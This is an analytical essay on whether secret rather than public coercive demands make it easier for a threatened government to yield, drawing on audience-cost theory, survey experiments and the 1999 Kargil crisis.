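# Secret Demands and Quiet Concessions: Does Privacy Help a Coerced State Back Down?

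## What a secret demand is and what the argument for it claims

A secret, or private, demand is one that a government makes of another, backed by a threat and delivered so that only a few officials on each side know of it. A public ultimatum, by contrast, is visible to both countries' publics and to other states. Some scholars of diplomacy have long argued that a private demand is more likely to succeed because the leaders who receive it can give way without humiliation at home. The argument matters most when a government has tied its prestige to what it is asked to give up. Nuclear weapons programmes are the usual historical example, and a state-backed artificial intelligence programme could be another.

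### Coercion, compellence and audience costs

Coercion means getting another party to do what you want by threatening it. In international politics, the state that makes the threat is the coercer and the state that receives it is the target. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that every coercive exchange has at least three components. These are a threatened punishment, a demand that tells the target how to avoid it, and a coercive assurance that the punishment will not follow if the target complies. The assurance often goes unspoken, since "stop or I'll shoot" already implies "if you stop, I won't", but the target still has to believe it, because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise treat a believable threat and a believable promise of restraint as both necessary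 parts of coercion.

The economist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into deterrence, which uses a threat to keep a state from starting something, and compellence, which uses a threat to make it stop or undo something it is already doing. Which category a threat falls into depends partly on the observer's perspective. In the 1950s, American officials saw their threats against China as protecting Taiwan, while to Beijing the same threats looked like an attempt to force China to accept its own division. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, avoids this problem by counting a threat as compellent only if the target must physically change the status quo to comply.

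Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects their reasons. The coercer has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. A target that gives in once may invite further demands. People also try harder to keep what they have than to make equivalent gains. The case for secrecy rests on the remaining reason, which is that compellence, as the political scientist Robert Art wrote, stirs a target's passions more directly "because of the pain and humiliation inflicted upon it".

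An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public position. The term comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Public threats therefore carry information, because a leader who is bluffing has reason to back down early, while the damage is still small, and one who keeps escalating in public probably means it. In Fearon's model, the observable military balance has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. The outcome depends on which leader would suffer more for retreating, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

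This result implies that going public can help or hurt a coercer. It ties the coercer's leader to the threat and makes the threat easier to believe, but it can also make it harder for the target's leader to back down. Fearon's later definition, quoted in Wikipedia's *Audience cost*, concerns leaders who escalate a dispute or issue threats and then fail to follow through. That fits the coercer better than the target, whose leader may never have threatened anybody and may still lose standing with voters, generals or party colleagues for obeying a foreign government. Humiliation cost is a convenient name for this particular audience cost, the political harm the target's leader suffers at home for being seen to yield to a foreign threat.

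Face, a looser and older term, means the standing a leader or country has in others' eyes. A leader can lose face before foreign governments as well as the domestic public. Saving face means yielding in a way that preserves that standing.

Strictly speaking, an ultimatum includes a time limit. Sechser cites Alexander George and Paul Gordon Lauren, scholars of coercive diplomacy, for that requirement, but finds that compellent threats seldom carry an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open. This debate commonly uses "public ultimatum" more loosely, to mean any open demand backed by a threat, with or without a deadline.

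### What exactly is secret

"Secret diplomacy" can mean hiding the demand, the threat behind it, or the concession, and a coercer and its target can hide any one of these without hiding the others.

Suppose a country jams the navigation signals of its neighbour's airliners with a transmitter near the border. The neighbour's ambassador privately tells the president that the neighbour will close its ports to the country's ships unless the jamming stops within a month. Two weeks later, work crews take down the masts, and the transport ministry announces that the equipment was obsolete. Anyone driving past can see the compliance, but because the demand was secret, the public doesn't know that the masts came down in response to a threat.

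In the reverse case, the neighbour's prime minister makes the same demand and threat on television. The president swears never to submit, leaves the masts standing, and quietly has the operators cut the power. The demand is public, but only the neighbour's engineers, who monitor the signal, know about the compliance. In another variant, the neighbour openly asks for an end to the jamming on grounds of air safety and mentions the ports only in the ambassador's private call. The demand and the compliance are then public and only the threat is secret, so the president can present the decision as a courtesy to travellers.

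All three versions give the president some protection, though from different things. A quiet concession is compliance that is either hidden, as when the operators cut the power, or visible but not recognised as yielding, as when the crews dismantle "obsolete" masts. Deniability, the target's ability to disown the story, also has two forms. A government may want to deny that it ever jammed anything, or only that anyone forced it to stop. If it has spent years denying that the transmitter exists, dismantling it openly ruins the first denial, even if the ambassador keeps the demand secret.

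A private demand is easy to confuse with related practices such as covert action, which is also secret. If the neighbour's agents blow up the transmitter at night, however, they do not ask the president to decide anything. A private demand works only if the target chooses to comply, so the people who make that choice have to know who is making the demand and what will happen if they refuse. The messenger does not have to be a head of state. Sechser's collection of threats includes the warning that Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general, gave the Soviet ambassador in a meeting during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. It is included because the Soviet side plainly believed that he spoke for President Kennedy.

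Vagueness is also different from secrecy. The recipient of a vague threat doesn't know what would satisfy the coercer, but a private demand can specify an exact date and tonnage. Pauly recalls that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq a senior American official, asked what Iran should learn from the war, replied "Take a number." The remark was public and menacing, but it gave Iran no indication of how to stay safe. When a demand is not explicit, a threat may fail simply because the target did not understand what the coercer wanted, so Sechser leaves out such episodes.

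A coercer may also promise something in return for compliance, such as money or a withdrawal of its own, and ask the target to keep the promise secret. This secrecy protects the coercer's leader, who would rather not explain the concession. Pauly distinguishes such inducements, which add a benefit, from assurances, which only make the punishment conditional. When a coercer makes a private demand and a secret promise in the same conversation and the target complies, it may have complied because of the promise, and historians who credit the privacy of the demand may be mistaken.

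### The argument in four premises

Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* summarizes the basic idea as states threatening privately to avoid arousing public feeling in the country they threaten. The idea comes from Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). In its formal model, a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. The argument requires four things to be true.

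1. Yielding to a known threat costs the target's leader something at home.
2. A private demand stays hidden from the people who would impose that cost.
3. The target still believes a private threat enough for it to matter.
4. What the coercer gains from privacy outweighs what it gives up, so compliance becomes more likely.

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let v be what the target loses by giving up the activity, h the humiliation cost, c the damage the threatened punishment would do, and p the probability, in the target's own estimate, that the coercer will carry out the threat if the target refuses. Assume for now that the target trusts the coercer not to punish it after it complies. Faced with a public ultimatum, the target complies when

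v + h < pc.

In private, the leader pays the humiliation cost only if the story gets out. Call the chance of that q. The threat may also be less believable without an audience, so replace p with a lower figure, p′. The target now complies when

v + qh < p′c.

Privacy therefore improves the coercer's prospects when

(1 − q)h > (p − p′)c.

The left side is the humiliation the leader avoids because the demand is secret, and the right side is the pressure the coercer loses by not making it public.

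Suppose the president would lose 30 by giving up the transmitter, 25 from public humiliation and 100 if the ports were closed. If the president thinks a public threat has an even chance of being real, the expected loss is 55 from complying and 50 from defying, so the jamming continues. If the demand is private, with a one-in-five chance of a leak, and the president thinks the threat has a 40 percent chance of being real, the expected loss is 35 from complying and 40 from defying, so the president takes the masts down. But if the president gives the private threat only a 25 percent chance of being real, the expected loss from defying falls to 25, and the private demand fails by a margin of 10. The coercer would have done better to make the demand on television, where it fell short by only 5.

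So a large h is not enough to make the case for secrecy. If the target is certain to find out that its own officials have talked, q is close to one and the left side is close to zero. If nobody at home would punish the leader for yielding, secrecy spares the leader nothing. A harsher threatened punishment c also weakens the case for secrecy, because each lost point of credibility then hurts the coercer more.

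The usual objection to a private threat is that the speaker risks nothing by making it, so a bluffer can make it as easily as anyone. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, answers that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, not just their dealings over the matter in dispute, and that a government that accepts this danger reveals something about its resolve whether or not the public hears the threat. If this is right, p′ need not be far below p.

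The algebra assumed that the target expects no punishment if it complies, which is often untrue. If the target thinks there is some chance r that the coercer will punish it anyway, its expected loss from complying rises by rc, whether the demand is secret or public. Secrecy does not obviously reduce r and could raise it, since a promise that nobody else heard is easier to break.

Privacy does not address every reason for refusing. Pauly lists four explanations that scholars give for failed coercion: the threat is too weak or too hard to believe, the concession would leave the target exposed later, the demand is too great, or the target expects to suffer even if it complies. A ruler whom a foreign power tells to leave office will probably refuse even if the demand is private. Secrecy can slightly ease the fear of looking weak, because other states do not see the concession, but the coercer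 does and may make further demands. The argument for secrecy therefore applies only to refusals in which the target could accept the concession itself but not its public meaning.

### How often threats work at all

Any increase in the likelihood of success starts from a low base. Pauly gathers published estimates that American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time. The estimates come from books on different subjects. The 18 percent goes back to Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's 1978 study of the American armed forces as a political instrument. The 29 percent comes from Alexander George and William Simons's 1994 work on coercive diplomacy, which George uses to cover inducements as well as threats, so that figure does not measure the effect of threats alone.

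Pauly takes the 31 percent figure from Art's contribution to a 2003 volume on American coercive diplomacy since the Cold War. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes coercive diplomacy as the threat or limited use of force against a state or group, which includes targets that are not governments. USIP reports that Art gave a lower figure when he spoke about the research, putting American success at 20 percent across cases ranging from Somalia and Kosovo to the 1994 negotiations with North Korea. It also reports his warning that objectives shift during such episodes and that success is hard to define.

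Pauly's highest figure, 36 percent, covers coercers of any nationality and rests on Sechser's data. Sechser counted 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41 percent. When the coercer spent more on its military than the target did, the target complied in 59 of 163 episodes, which is Pauly's 36 percent. In the other 47 episodes, it complied in 28, or 60 percent. This gap does not show that military strength makes threats less effective, because stronger states may make demands that are harder to achieve.

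In Sechser's data, nuclear-armed coercers got full compliance from non-nuclear targets in 6 of 33 episodes, or 18 percent. The match with Blechman and Kaplan's figure is a coincidence. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent. According to Pauly, Alexander Downes separately averaged the major studies of coercion in general and got an average success rate of 35 percent.

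The definition of success affects these rates as much as the choice of cases does. Sechser's 41 percent excludes partial compliance, which counts as success in Pauly's theory because the target changed its behaviour. Both Sechser and Pauly count a change as success only if the threat caused it. In 1979 Iran rejected the demand to free its American hostages. It released them in 1981, but Sechser does not count this as a success because the threat of force had faded by then.

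None of the figures is a rate for public ultimatums alone. Sechser's count mixes open demands with at least one that a single envoy delivered in a private meeting, so 41 percent is not a public baseline for judging private demands. A proper comparison would match private demands with public ones of similar size and seriousness, but few records exist for this. Gill and Spirling note that researchers cannot yet say which subjects diplomats discuss privately and which publicly.

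## The political cost of yielding to a public threat

Experiments support the first premise, that citizens punish a leader for giving in to a threat they know about. The size of the punishment varies a good deal, and some historians doubt that it matters much in real crises.

### How a threat can harden its target

In the earlier example, a president's transmitter jams the neighbour's airliners. Before the threat, the transmitter is a matter of defence policy, and the president can weigh its usefulness against complaints about air safety. Once the neighbour's prime minister announces on television that the ports will close unless the masts come down, removing them also means obeying a foreigner, and voters who had never heard of the transmitter form opinions about it.

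Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, use "provocation" for cases in which a threat or an attack makes the target more determined to resist. They explain it by concern for honour and reputation. Concern for honour is emotional and cultural, and many societies hold that people who let an insult or a threat pass lose their right to respect. Concern for reputation is more calculating, because the target worries that giving way once will invite new challenges. Woodrow Wilson made this argument about German attacks before the United States entered the First World War, warning that many other humiliations would follow if the country accepted "a single abatement of right". From their review of historical cases, Dafoe and colleagues conclude that incidents provoke more when they are explicit, public and disrespectful, and when nobody apologises for them.

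A public threat also helps the leader's rivals. An opposition politician who thinks the transmitter is useless can still accuse the president of taking orders from abroad. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) describes a similar incentive when leaders abandon their own threats, because even people who favoured backing down may want a new leader afterwards if they expect the replacement to bargain better. The same could apply when a leader yields to someone else's threat.

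The president will probably also answer the prime minister in public, most naturally by vowing never to submit. Yielding would then mean breaking a promise as well as obeying a foreigner. Li and Chen (2018) found in survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults that empty threats and broken commitments substantially reduced approval of the government, because respondents worried about China's international reputation. A leader who receives a private demand has no occasion to make such a vow.

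For these reasons the humiliation cost, h in the earlier algebra, may grow with the threat. The president in that example expected to lose 55 by complying with the public ultimatum and 50 by defying it. Suppose the neighbour adds a trade ban, which raises the threatened damage from 100 to 130, and uses harsher language, which raises the humiliation cost from 25 to 45. If there is still an even chance that the threat is real, the president now expects to lose 75 by complying and 65 by defying. Compliance is now worse than defiance by 10 instead of 5, even though the threatened damage is greater.

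Dafoe and colleagues cite the XYZ Affair as a case in which a demand caused outrage without any immediate harm. In 1797, French agents privately asked American diplomats for bribes. After President John Adams released the diplomats' reports the following year, Americans responded with fury and the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute".

### Face and threats in the laboratory

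Psychologists studied the effect on a small scale long before political scientists ran surveys about it. Johnson (1971), in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, had 20 male students play a board game in which each represented a nation. They moved towards one of three goals, worth 3,000, 1,000 and 300 points, and the points determined their pay. The opponent was Johnson's accomplice, who always headed for the 3,000-point goal and could fine the student. After the student's first move, the accomplice sent a note threatening a 3,000-point fine for going there. A student who complied could take the 1,000-point goal unopposed. A student who defied the threat, reached the 3,000-point goal first and was then fined would end up with nothing.

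Johnson gave the same note to two groups of ten students and varied only the person who plotted the moves on a wall map, using a man for one group and an attractive woman for the other. He chose a woman because earlier research suggested that male students in a competition cared more about how they looked to a female audience. Nine students complied at once in front of the man, and the tenth complied later. In front of the woman, two complied at once, four complied later and four never did. The students in her group also cared less about avoiding the fine, and they saw the opponent as more foolish but less greedy. Johnson concluded that they had stopped seeing the game as a contest for money and saw the threat as a personal attack. He recommended delivering threats in private.

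That advice goes further than the experiment supports, because Johnson never compared a private threat with a public one. The woman's presence may also have changed more than the need to save face, since a student who wants to impress somebody may play more boldly whether or not he has been threatened. The game does resemble compellence more than Johnson's label, deterrence, suggests, because he analysed only students who had already set off for the richest goal. To comply, they had to turn back in front of an observer.

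Johnson also describes a 1968 experiment by Brown that separates humiliation from material loss more cleanly. An accomplice exploited all the subjects in a bargaining game. An audience then told some of them that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others that they had looked good. The humiliated subjects retaliated more often and more severely, even though doing so meant giving up winnings. Pruitt and Johnson found in 1970 that bargainers with a strong need to save face were less likely to reach an agreement, unless an outsider intervened.

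These experiments show that people will pay to avoid looking weak in front of others, but they are little help in estimating how much a government would sacrifice for the same reason. The subjects were students who played for small stakes and had only minutes to react. A president has advisers and usually has time to prepare an explanation, but can also lose office.

### What American voters will accept

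Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, measured the public reaction that an elected leader would have to worry about. In the summer of 2012, 2,500 American adults read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. In one version, the Russian leader claimed the area by right and said that if negotiators did not respect Russia's rights, "we will see that they are respected on the battlefield". In the other, he called for negotiations involving the international community. Respondents then learned that the dispute had ended either in one of eleven negotiated divisions of the territory or in a war that killed about 1,500 service members on each side and gave one country everything. They then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the dispute.

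When the United States settled for less than half of the territory, 38.2 percent approved after the mild statement and 31.5 percent after the threatening one, a drop of 6.7 percentage points. For the worst settlements, the drop estimated with a statistical model was almost 10 points. The threat also raised approval of a successful war from 28 to 46 percent.

Together these shifts change what a president who cares only about approval should do. After the mild statement, respondents preferred every settlement to war, including one that gave Russia all of the territory. After the threat, a president who could get only 20 percent of the territory by negotiating would gain approval by fighting if the chance of victory was at least 40 percent.

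Even so, the terms of the settlement mattered much more than the Russian leader's tone. Approval rose from 29 percent when the United States got nothing to 80 percent when it got half, and 29 points of that increase came as its share rose from 40 to 50 percent. In terms of the earlier algebra, voters cared more about what the country gave up (v) than about the humiliation of giving it up under threat (h).

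The experiment probably understates the political damage from humiliation. Opposition politicians criticised the president in every version, so the results leave out any extra attacks that a foreign threat would encourage. Reactions also differed by party. Democrats' approval of a successful war rose by more than 40 points when the Russian leader turned aggressive, while Republicans' approval stayed at 55 to 56 percent. Both Russian statements were public, so the 6.7-point difference compares yielding to a public threat with yielding to a polite public request, and does not measure the effect of keeping the demand secret.

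Gottfried and Trager also cite Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, who reacted to public pressure in much the same way. During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, he warned the Soviets that the United States would make none of the compromises under discussion if their pressure continued. He spoke of teaching a lesson to "people who like to make great speeches". The remark may have been sincere, but it was also useful to him as a negotiator.

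Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tested a harsher kind of coercion, in which an American dies, using scenarios about American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. According to *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the work, the researchers divided 1,761 respondents in the United States into five groups. Among those who read about a Chinese attack that killed an American pilot, 64 percent were willing to use military force to back American claims, compared with 40 percent in the control group. Reading about the attack also made respondents more willing to accept economic losses, military casualties and the risk of war.

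Respondents who read that two planes flying dangerously close to each other had collided, killing the American pilot, preferred more escalation than those who read that the planes had narrowly missed. Both groups held similar beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities, which suggests that an attack does not harden opinion simply by revealing that China is more hostile than people had thought. Nor does the effect seem to come from greater commitment to any cause for which someone has already died. When the pilot died because his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol, respondents were no more determined than the control group on any of the four measures.

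This is good evidence that coercion can make a public more determined to resist. It is weaker evidence about spoken demands, since none of the scenarios centred on one and the study did not vary whether the incident became public. The reasons respondents gave also fit an explanation based on honour better than one based on reputation. The attack and the collision made them care much more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but had only a suggestive effect on their concern for America's reputation.

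### Chinese and Taiwanese opinion

A researcher could isolate the humiliation cost by keeping the concession the same and changing only the reason for it. Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* (2017) came close to this with a survey experiment in China in 2015. Respondents considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader made a concession. In some versions the leader pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to the country's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. In another the leader backed down in response to American military threats.

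Respondents objected less to the concession than to the appearance of being forced into it. Each of the first four approaches raised approval above the baseline support for a concession, but backing down in the face of American threats lowered approval below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks.

This supports the premise that yielding to a known threat hurts a leader politically, but it also suggests that a leader can concede openly and avoid much of the damage as long as the threat stays secret. Accepting United Nations mediation helped in China, much as outside intervention helped the bargainers in Pruitt and Johnson's laboratory. A coercer that has already made its threat public might therefore do better to find a mediator than to start secret talks that nobody will believe are unrelated to the threat.

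Taiwan provides evidence from real pressure rather than an imagined crisis. *Stand Up Like a Taiwanese* (2023) attributes growing public defiance there to the increasing frequency and scope of Chinese coercion. The trend is consistent with the idea that threats provoke resistance, but it does not establish how much of the resistance comes from resentment at the threats. Many Taiwanese might refuse Beijing's demands even without threats, and their distrust of the Chinese government was growing over the same period.

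The most direct evidence on publicity comes from foreign policy specialists rather than voters. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Andrew Chubb, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, reports how experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and six Indo-Pacific countries responded to a hypothetical crisis with China. The two governments first handled the crisis in private, and Chubb then introduced Chinese publicity and expressions of public opinion. The publicity was more likely to push the experts towards approving a military response and standing firm under economic punishment than towards caution and compromise.

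Going public also made China look more determined, particularly to the American, British and Australian experts. Before that, the Americans had been the most confident that China would back down. Publicity thus made the coercer more believable and the target less willing to yield, as the argument for secrecy predicts. But the private stage came first, so some of the hardening may have been a reaction to a worsening crisis rather than to the publicity. The experts' answers also reflect their own judgment of good policy more than any fear of voters.

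### Do leaders pay this cost in real crises?

Survey respondents risk nothing by disapproving of an imaginary president. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders usually avoid threats that commit them unambiguously, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's actions match earlier words. *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, examines a dozen crises between great powers and finds little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them.

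Both works are mainly about leaders who make threats and then fail to carry them out, so they count more against Fearon's theory than against the humiliation cost. Snyder and Borghard even say that publics care about national honour and a reputation for resolve whether or not their own leader has made an explicit threat, which is close to what the argument for secrecy requires.

Defenders of audience cost theory also reply that historians should not expect to find many leaders who incurred these costs. Weeks cites the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who argues that leaders try to avoid the situations in which the costs would become visible. If a prime minister refuses an ultimatum because yielding would end her career, the historical record will show a refusal and no punishment. Gottfried and Trager chose an experiment partly because it let them observe reactions to outcomes that a real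 leader would have avoided.

The reply is sound, but it makes the theory hard to refute with historical evidence, because there would be no punished leaders to find whether the political cost of yielding was very high or nonexistent. Archives can help if they show leaders discussing the domestic consequences of yielding before they decided. The experiments show that many people dislike concessions made under threat, but without such records they do not establish that this dislike often determines what governments do.

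Any target has a reason to exaggerate the humiliation it would suffer by yielding, since a coercer that believes the claim may ask for less. The claim could also persuade the coercer to keep its demand private, which may suit a target that wants to refuse without facing pressure from other states. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often stresses that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling public opinion.

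### When the government shapes the news

An authoritarian government can try to avoid the humiliation of yielding by keeping a foreign threat out of the newspapers or describing a retreat as a victory. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, tested how well such efforts work in two survey experiments in China, one about a hypothetical crisis and one that selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success or referred to a shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers. They even approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that lead to nothing.

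The tools had limits. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) used two further survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to show that leaders who denounce foreign actions as provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to take tough action. Leaders often make such denunciations, whether the offence is real, exaggerated or only remembered. A government that publicises a foreign threat to rally support may therefore make giving in later more unpopular.

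Street protests can make yielding even more politically damaging. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that because nationalist protests are risky and hard to repress, foreigners can infer something about a government's intentions from whether it allows or stifles them. A government can keep its options open by sending crowds home, since letting them gather makes a later concession more dangerous for it.

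Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that public opinion can matter even when the leader is not politically vulnerable and has not accepted the risk of street protests. Vivid displays of mass anger draw foreign attention to the government's threats, and by visibly managing that anger, the government reassures foreigners that the threats are conditional. If Chubb is right, displays of anger in a target state are poor evidence of how much its leader would suffer for yielding.

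An autocratic target can therefore influence its humiliation cost, most easily before the threat becomes widely known, and a private demand gives it that opportunity. Once a foreign leader has made the threat on television and the state media have replied with outrage, officials have to explain away a story they helped spread.

### Leaders who do not face voters

In many dictatorships, insiders are a more dangerous audience for the leader than the public. Weeks argues that most authoritarian leaders depend on generals, party officials or relatives who can remove them. Each of these insiders would like to join a successful move against a weak leader, but anyone who moves alone risks prison or death. They can solve this coordination problem if the leader does not personally control the secret police and if they expect to keep their posts under a successor.

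The Soviet leadership met both conditions in 1964. The officials who planned to oust Nikita Khrushchev first secured the support of the KGB, the security police, and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev personally controlled no police force that could have discovered and punished them, and nearly all top officials kept their positions after he fell. Members of Argentina's military junta likewise removed three of their own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

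In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung placed many relatives in high office and once purged 17 of the 26 members of the Politburo, the party's top committee. Weeks calls regimes like his personalist and expects their leaders to face little organised punishment. She expects the same of monarchs who rule without a powerful extended family, but a ruling family that shares power can replace a king who endangers the dynasty. In her statistical analysis of military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy in signalling their resolve.

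Weeks's theory concerns leaders who make threats and must be adjusted to apply to targets. Audience costs add credibility to a threat only if foreigners can see that the leader could lose office for backing down, which is why Weeks expects new democracies and unstable dictatorships to signal poorly. But a targeted leader who fears removal has a reason to refuse whether or not foreigners can see the danger. Humiliation costs may therefore be high in some regimes that Weeks considers bad at signalling, and a coercer may have trouble recognising them.

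For a secure personalist ruler, the domestic part of the humiliation cost may be close to zero, so keeping the demand private would do little to protect him at home. Such a ruler may still refuse out of pride or fear of looking weak abroad. In a party dictatorship or a military junta, the cost depends on the leader's colleagues, who are usually well informed. Weeks notes that a leader who makes a threat and then backs down could hardly hide this from regime insiders, even without a free press. A concession to a foreign government might be just as hard to hide, because some of the people who could remove the leader may also have to carry it out.

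## Who must not find out, and how secrets fail

The second premise is that a private demand stays hidden from the people who would punish the target's leader for yielding. This is fairly plausible for ordinary voters but much less so for insiders.

### Five audiences

A private demand is easiest to hide from the general public. In the transmitter example, voters who see the masts come down have little reason to doubt the official explanation.

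It is harder to hide the demand from the ruling elite. A president can accept it alone only if he can order the shutdown without anyone else's approval. If a cabinet or party committee has to agree, its members will ask why the country is giving up a useful transmitter, and he can't answer truthfully without revealing the threat.

The armed forces may learn of the demand even if nobody tells them, because soldiers may operate the transmitter and the intelligence service may be listening to the president. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, took an Indian envoy for a walk in his garden, apparently because he suspected his own house was bugged, according to a book quoted in Dawn's *Nawaz, Vajpayee spoke over phone in midst of Kargil war, says book*.

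The officials who run the programme have to carry out the order, so they learn of the concession but not necessarily the reason for it. An engineer knows whether the equipment is really obsolete, though, and if it isn't, can guess the real reason. The main risk to the president is that engineers will share their suspicions with people who could overthrow the government.

The coercer often tells allies about its demand because it wants their help. Before President Bill Clinton met Sharif in July 1999, American officials briefed the Saudi ambassador, who agreed to press Sharif on the drive from the airport. The British prime minister also pressed him. Clinton telephoned the Indian prime minister during a break in the talks.

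So in many countries, a private demand is hidden most reliably from the audience least able to remove the leader. This is the main objection to the second premise, and a strong one, but privacy still has some use against insiders. As Weeks argues, people who want to oust a leader have to coordinate, and a concession the public doesn't know about gives them no public outrage to act on. Insiders whom the leader consulted also share responsibility for yielding, and some may have their own reasons to keep quiet.

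### Kargil, 1999

Over the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir between the two countries. India discovered the intrusion in May and fought to retake the heights. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Pakistan claimed the fighters were mujahideen, Kashmiri guerrillas it did not control.

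The United States pressed its demand publicly. According to *Back from nuclear brink* (2004) by Strobe Talbott, who was deputy secretary of state during the crisis, Washington announced that most of the roughly 700 intruders belonged to the Pakistani army. It also let it be known that it would hold up a $100 million International Monetary Fund loan unless Sharif ordered a pullback. The Belfer Center's *Diplomatic Fiasco* recounts that the leading industrial nations, meeting in Cologne, also called for a withdrawal.

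The most important exchange took place in private on 4 July, when Sharif met Clinton at Blair House, the presidential guest house in Washington. For part of the meeting, the only other person in the room was Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia, whose account Dawn printed at length. Riedel had advised Clinton to mention intelligence about Pakistan's nuclear preparations only when Sharif was away from his aides, because the Pakistani foreign secretary was close to military intelligence. Sharif twice asked for Riedel to leave too, but Clinton refused because he wanted a record.

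Clinton had brought two press statements. One praised Sharif as a peacemaker for pulling back. The other blamed Pakistan for the crisis and mentioned its support for terrorism. In their private meeting, Clinton threatened to release the second statement that night. Sharif denied having ordered any nuclear preparations, said that he feared for his life, and agreed to withdraw.

The Americans also wanted Sharif to survive politically, and Talbott writes that they looked for "just enough cover" for him to go home and give the orders. The wording of the agreement helped provide that cover. In the American draft that Talbott quotes, "the prime minister has agreed to take concrete and immediate steps" to restore the Line of Control. In the published *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999), both leaders agree that "concrete steps will be taken", but the text does not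 specify who would take them or how soon.

Reporters saw through this the same afternoon. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Official on President's Meeting* (1999), one asked whether only Pakistan would withdraw, and an official replied that the forces at issue were those that had crossed to the Indian side. Another asked whether Sharif had admitted having troops in Kargil, and the officials declined to answer.

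Sharif kept up the cover story at home. In his 12 July speech, published as *Pakistani Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif's Address to the Nation* (1999), he denied acting under pressure and said his government had appealed to the mujahideen to come down from the heights. He presented Clinton's promise to take a "personal interest" in the Kashmir talks as a diplomatic gain. Opposition politicians still called the withdrawal a betrayal, according to the University of Texas' *India Update*, and Islamic militants called for the struggle to continue.

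The speech could not deceive the army, whatever it did for voters, because the army had planned the operation and knew more about it than most of the civilian government did. In The Friday Times' *Revisiting the Kargil Misadventure*, William Milam, the American ambassador at the time, recalls telling the Foreign Ministry official in charge of Indian affairs that regular Pakistani troops were fighting at Kargil. The official looked stunned by the news, which Milam had learned from the Pakistani army.

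Sharif may even have wanted the army to see the pressure. According to Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton*, by a former Indian diplomat, Clinton believed that Sharif had come to Washington partly so that American pressure would give him cover to order his army to withdraw. A visible threat from a superpower may be a weak civilian leader's best excuse for backing down, though the argument for secrecy assumes that yielding to a threat makes a leader look weaker.

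### What the coup can be blamed on

On 12 October 1999 the army overthrew Sharif. Riedel later wrote, in a passage quoted in the news article *Kargil war*, that Sharif had lost his job because of the withdrawal. Some evidence supports this. Sharif was already afraid of his generals when he reached Washington, and in September he sent his brother there for talks that were supposed to be about Kashmir. The brother wanted to discuss only how the United States could help Sharif stay in power, and came close to telling Riedel that a coup was coming.

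The immediate trigger was Sharif's attempt to remove the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was on an official visit to Sri Lanka. The army seized power the same day. The generals liked to call this a "counter coup", according to a Dawn article published twenty years later. In his first address afterwards, published in The Tribune, Musharraf accused the government of interfering with the army and trying to politicise it. In his speech of 17 October, reproduced in *Military Coup in Pakistan* (1999), he complained that Pakistan had "lost our honour, our dignity". Some listeners may have connected this with Kargil, but the reason he gave for taking power was again that Sharif had sown dissension in the ranks.

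Musharraf had an obvious interest in this version because he had led the Kargil operation. The evidence also conflicts on whether he opposed the withdrawal. The Saudi ambassador told Riedel that Sharif's military chiefs were pressing for a tough stand. Milam, who sat in on a meeting with Musharraf in late June, became convinced that the general already wanted to cut his losses and have the prime minister take the blame. Sharif's party, which was hardly neutral, later made the same charge, according to Dawn. Both accounts could be true, because a general can want a retreat and still make someone else order it. Musharraf did not oppose pulling back in principle. Five days after the coup, he announced a unilateral withdrawal of forces from the Indian border, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani Vows to Lead Nation to Democracy* reported.

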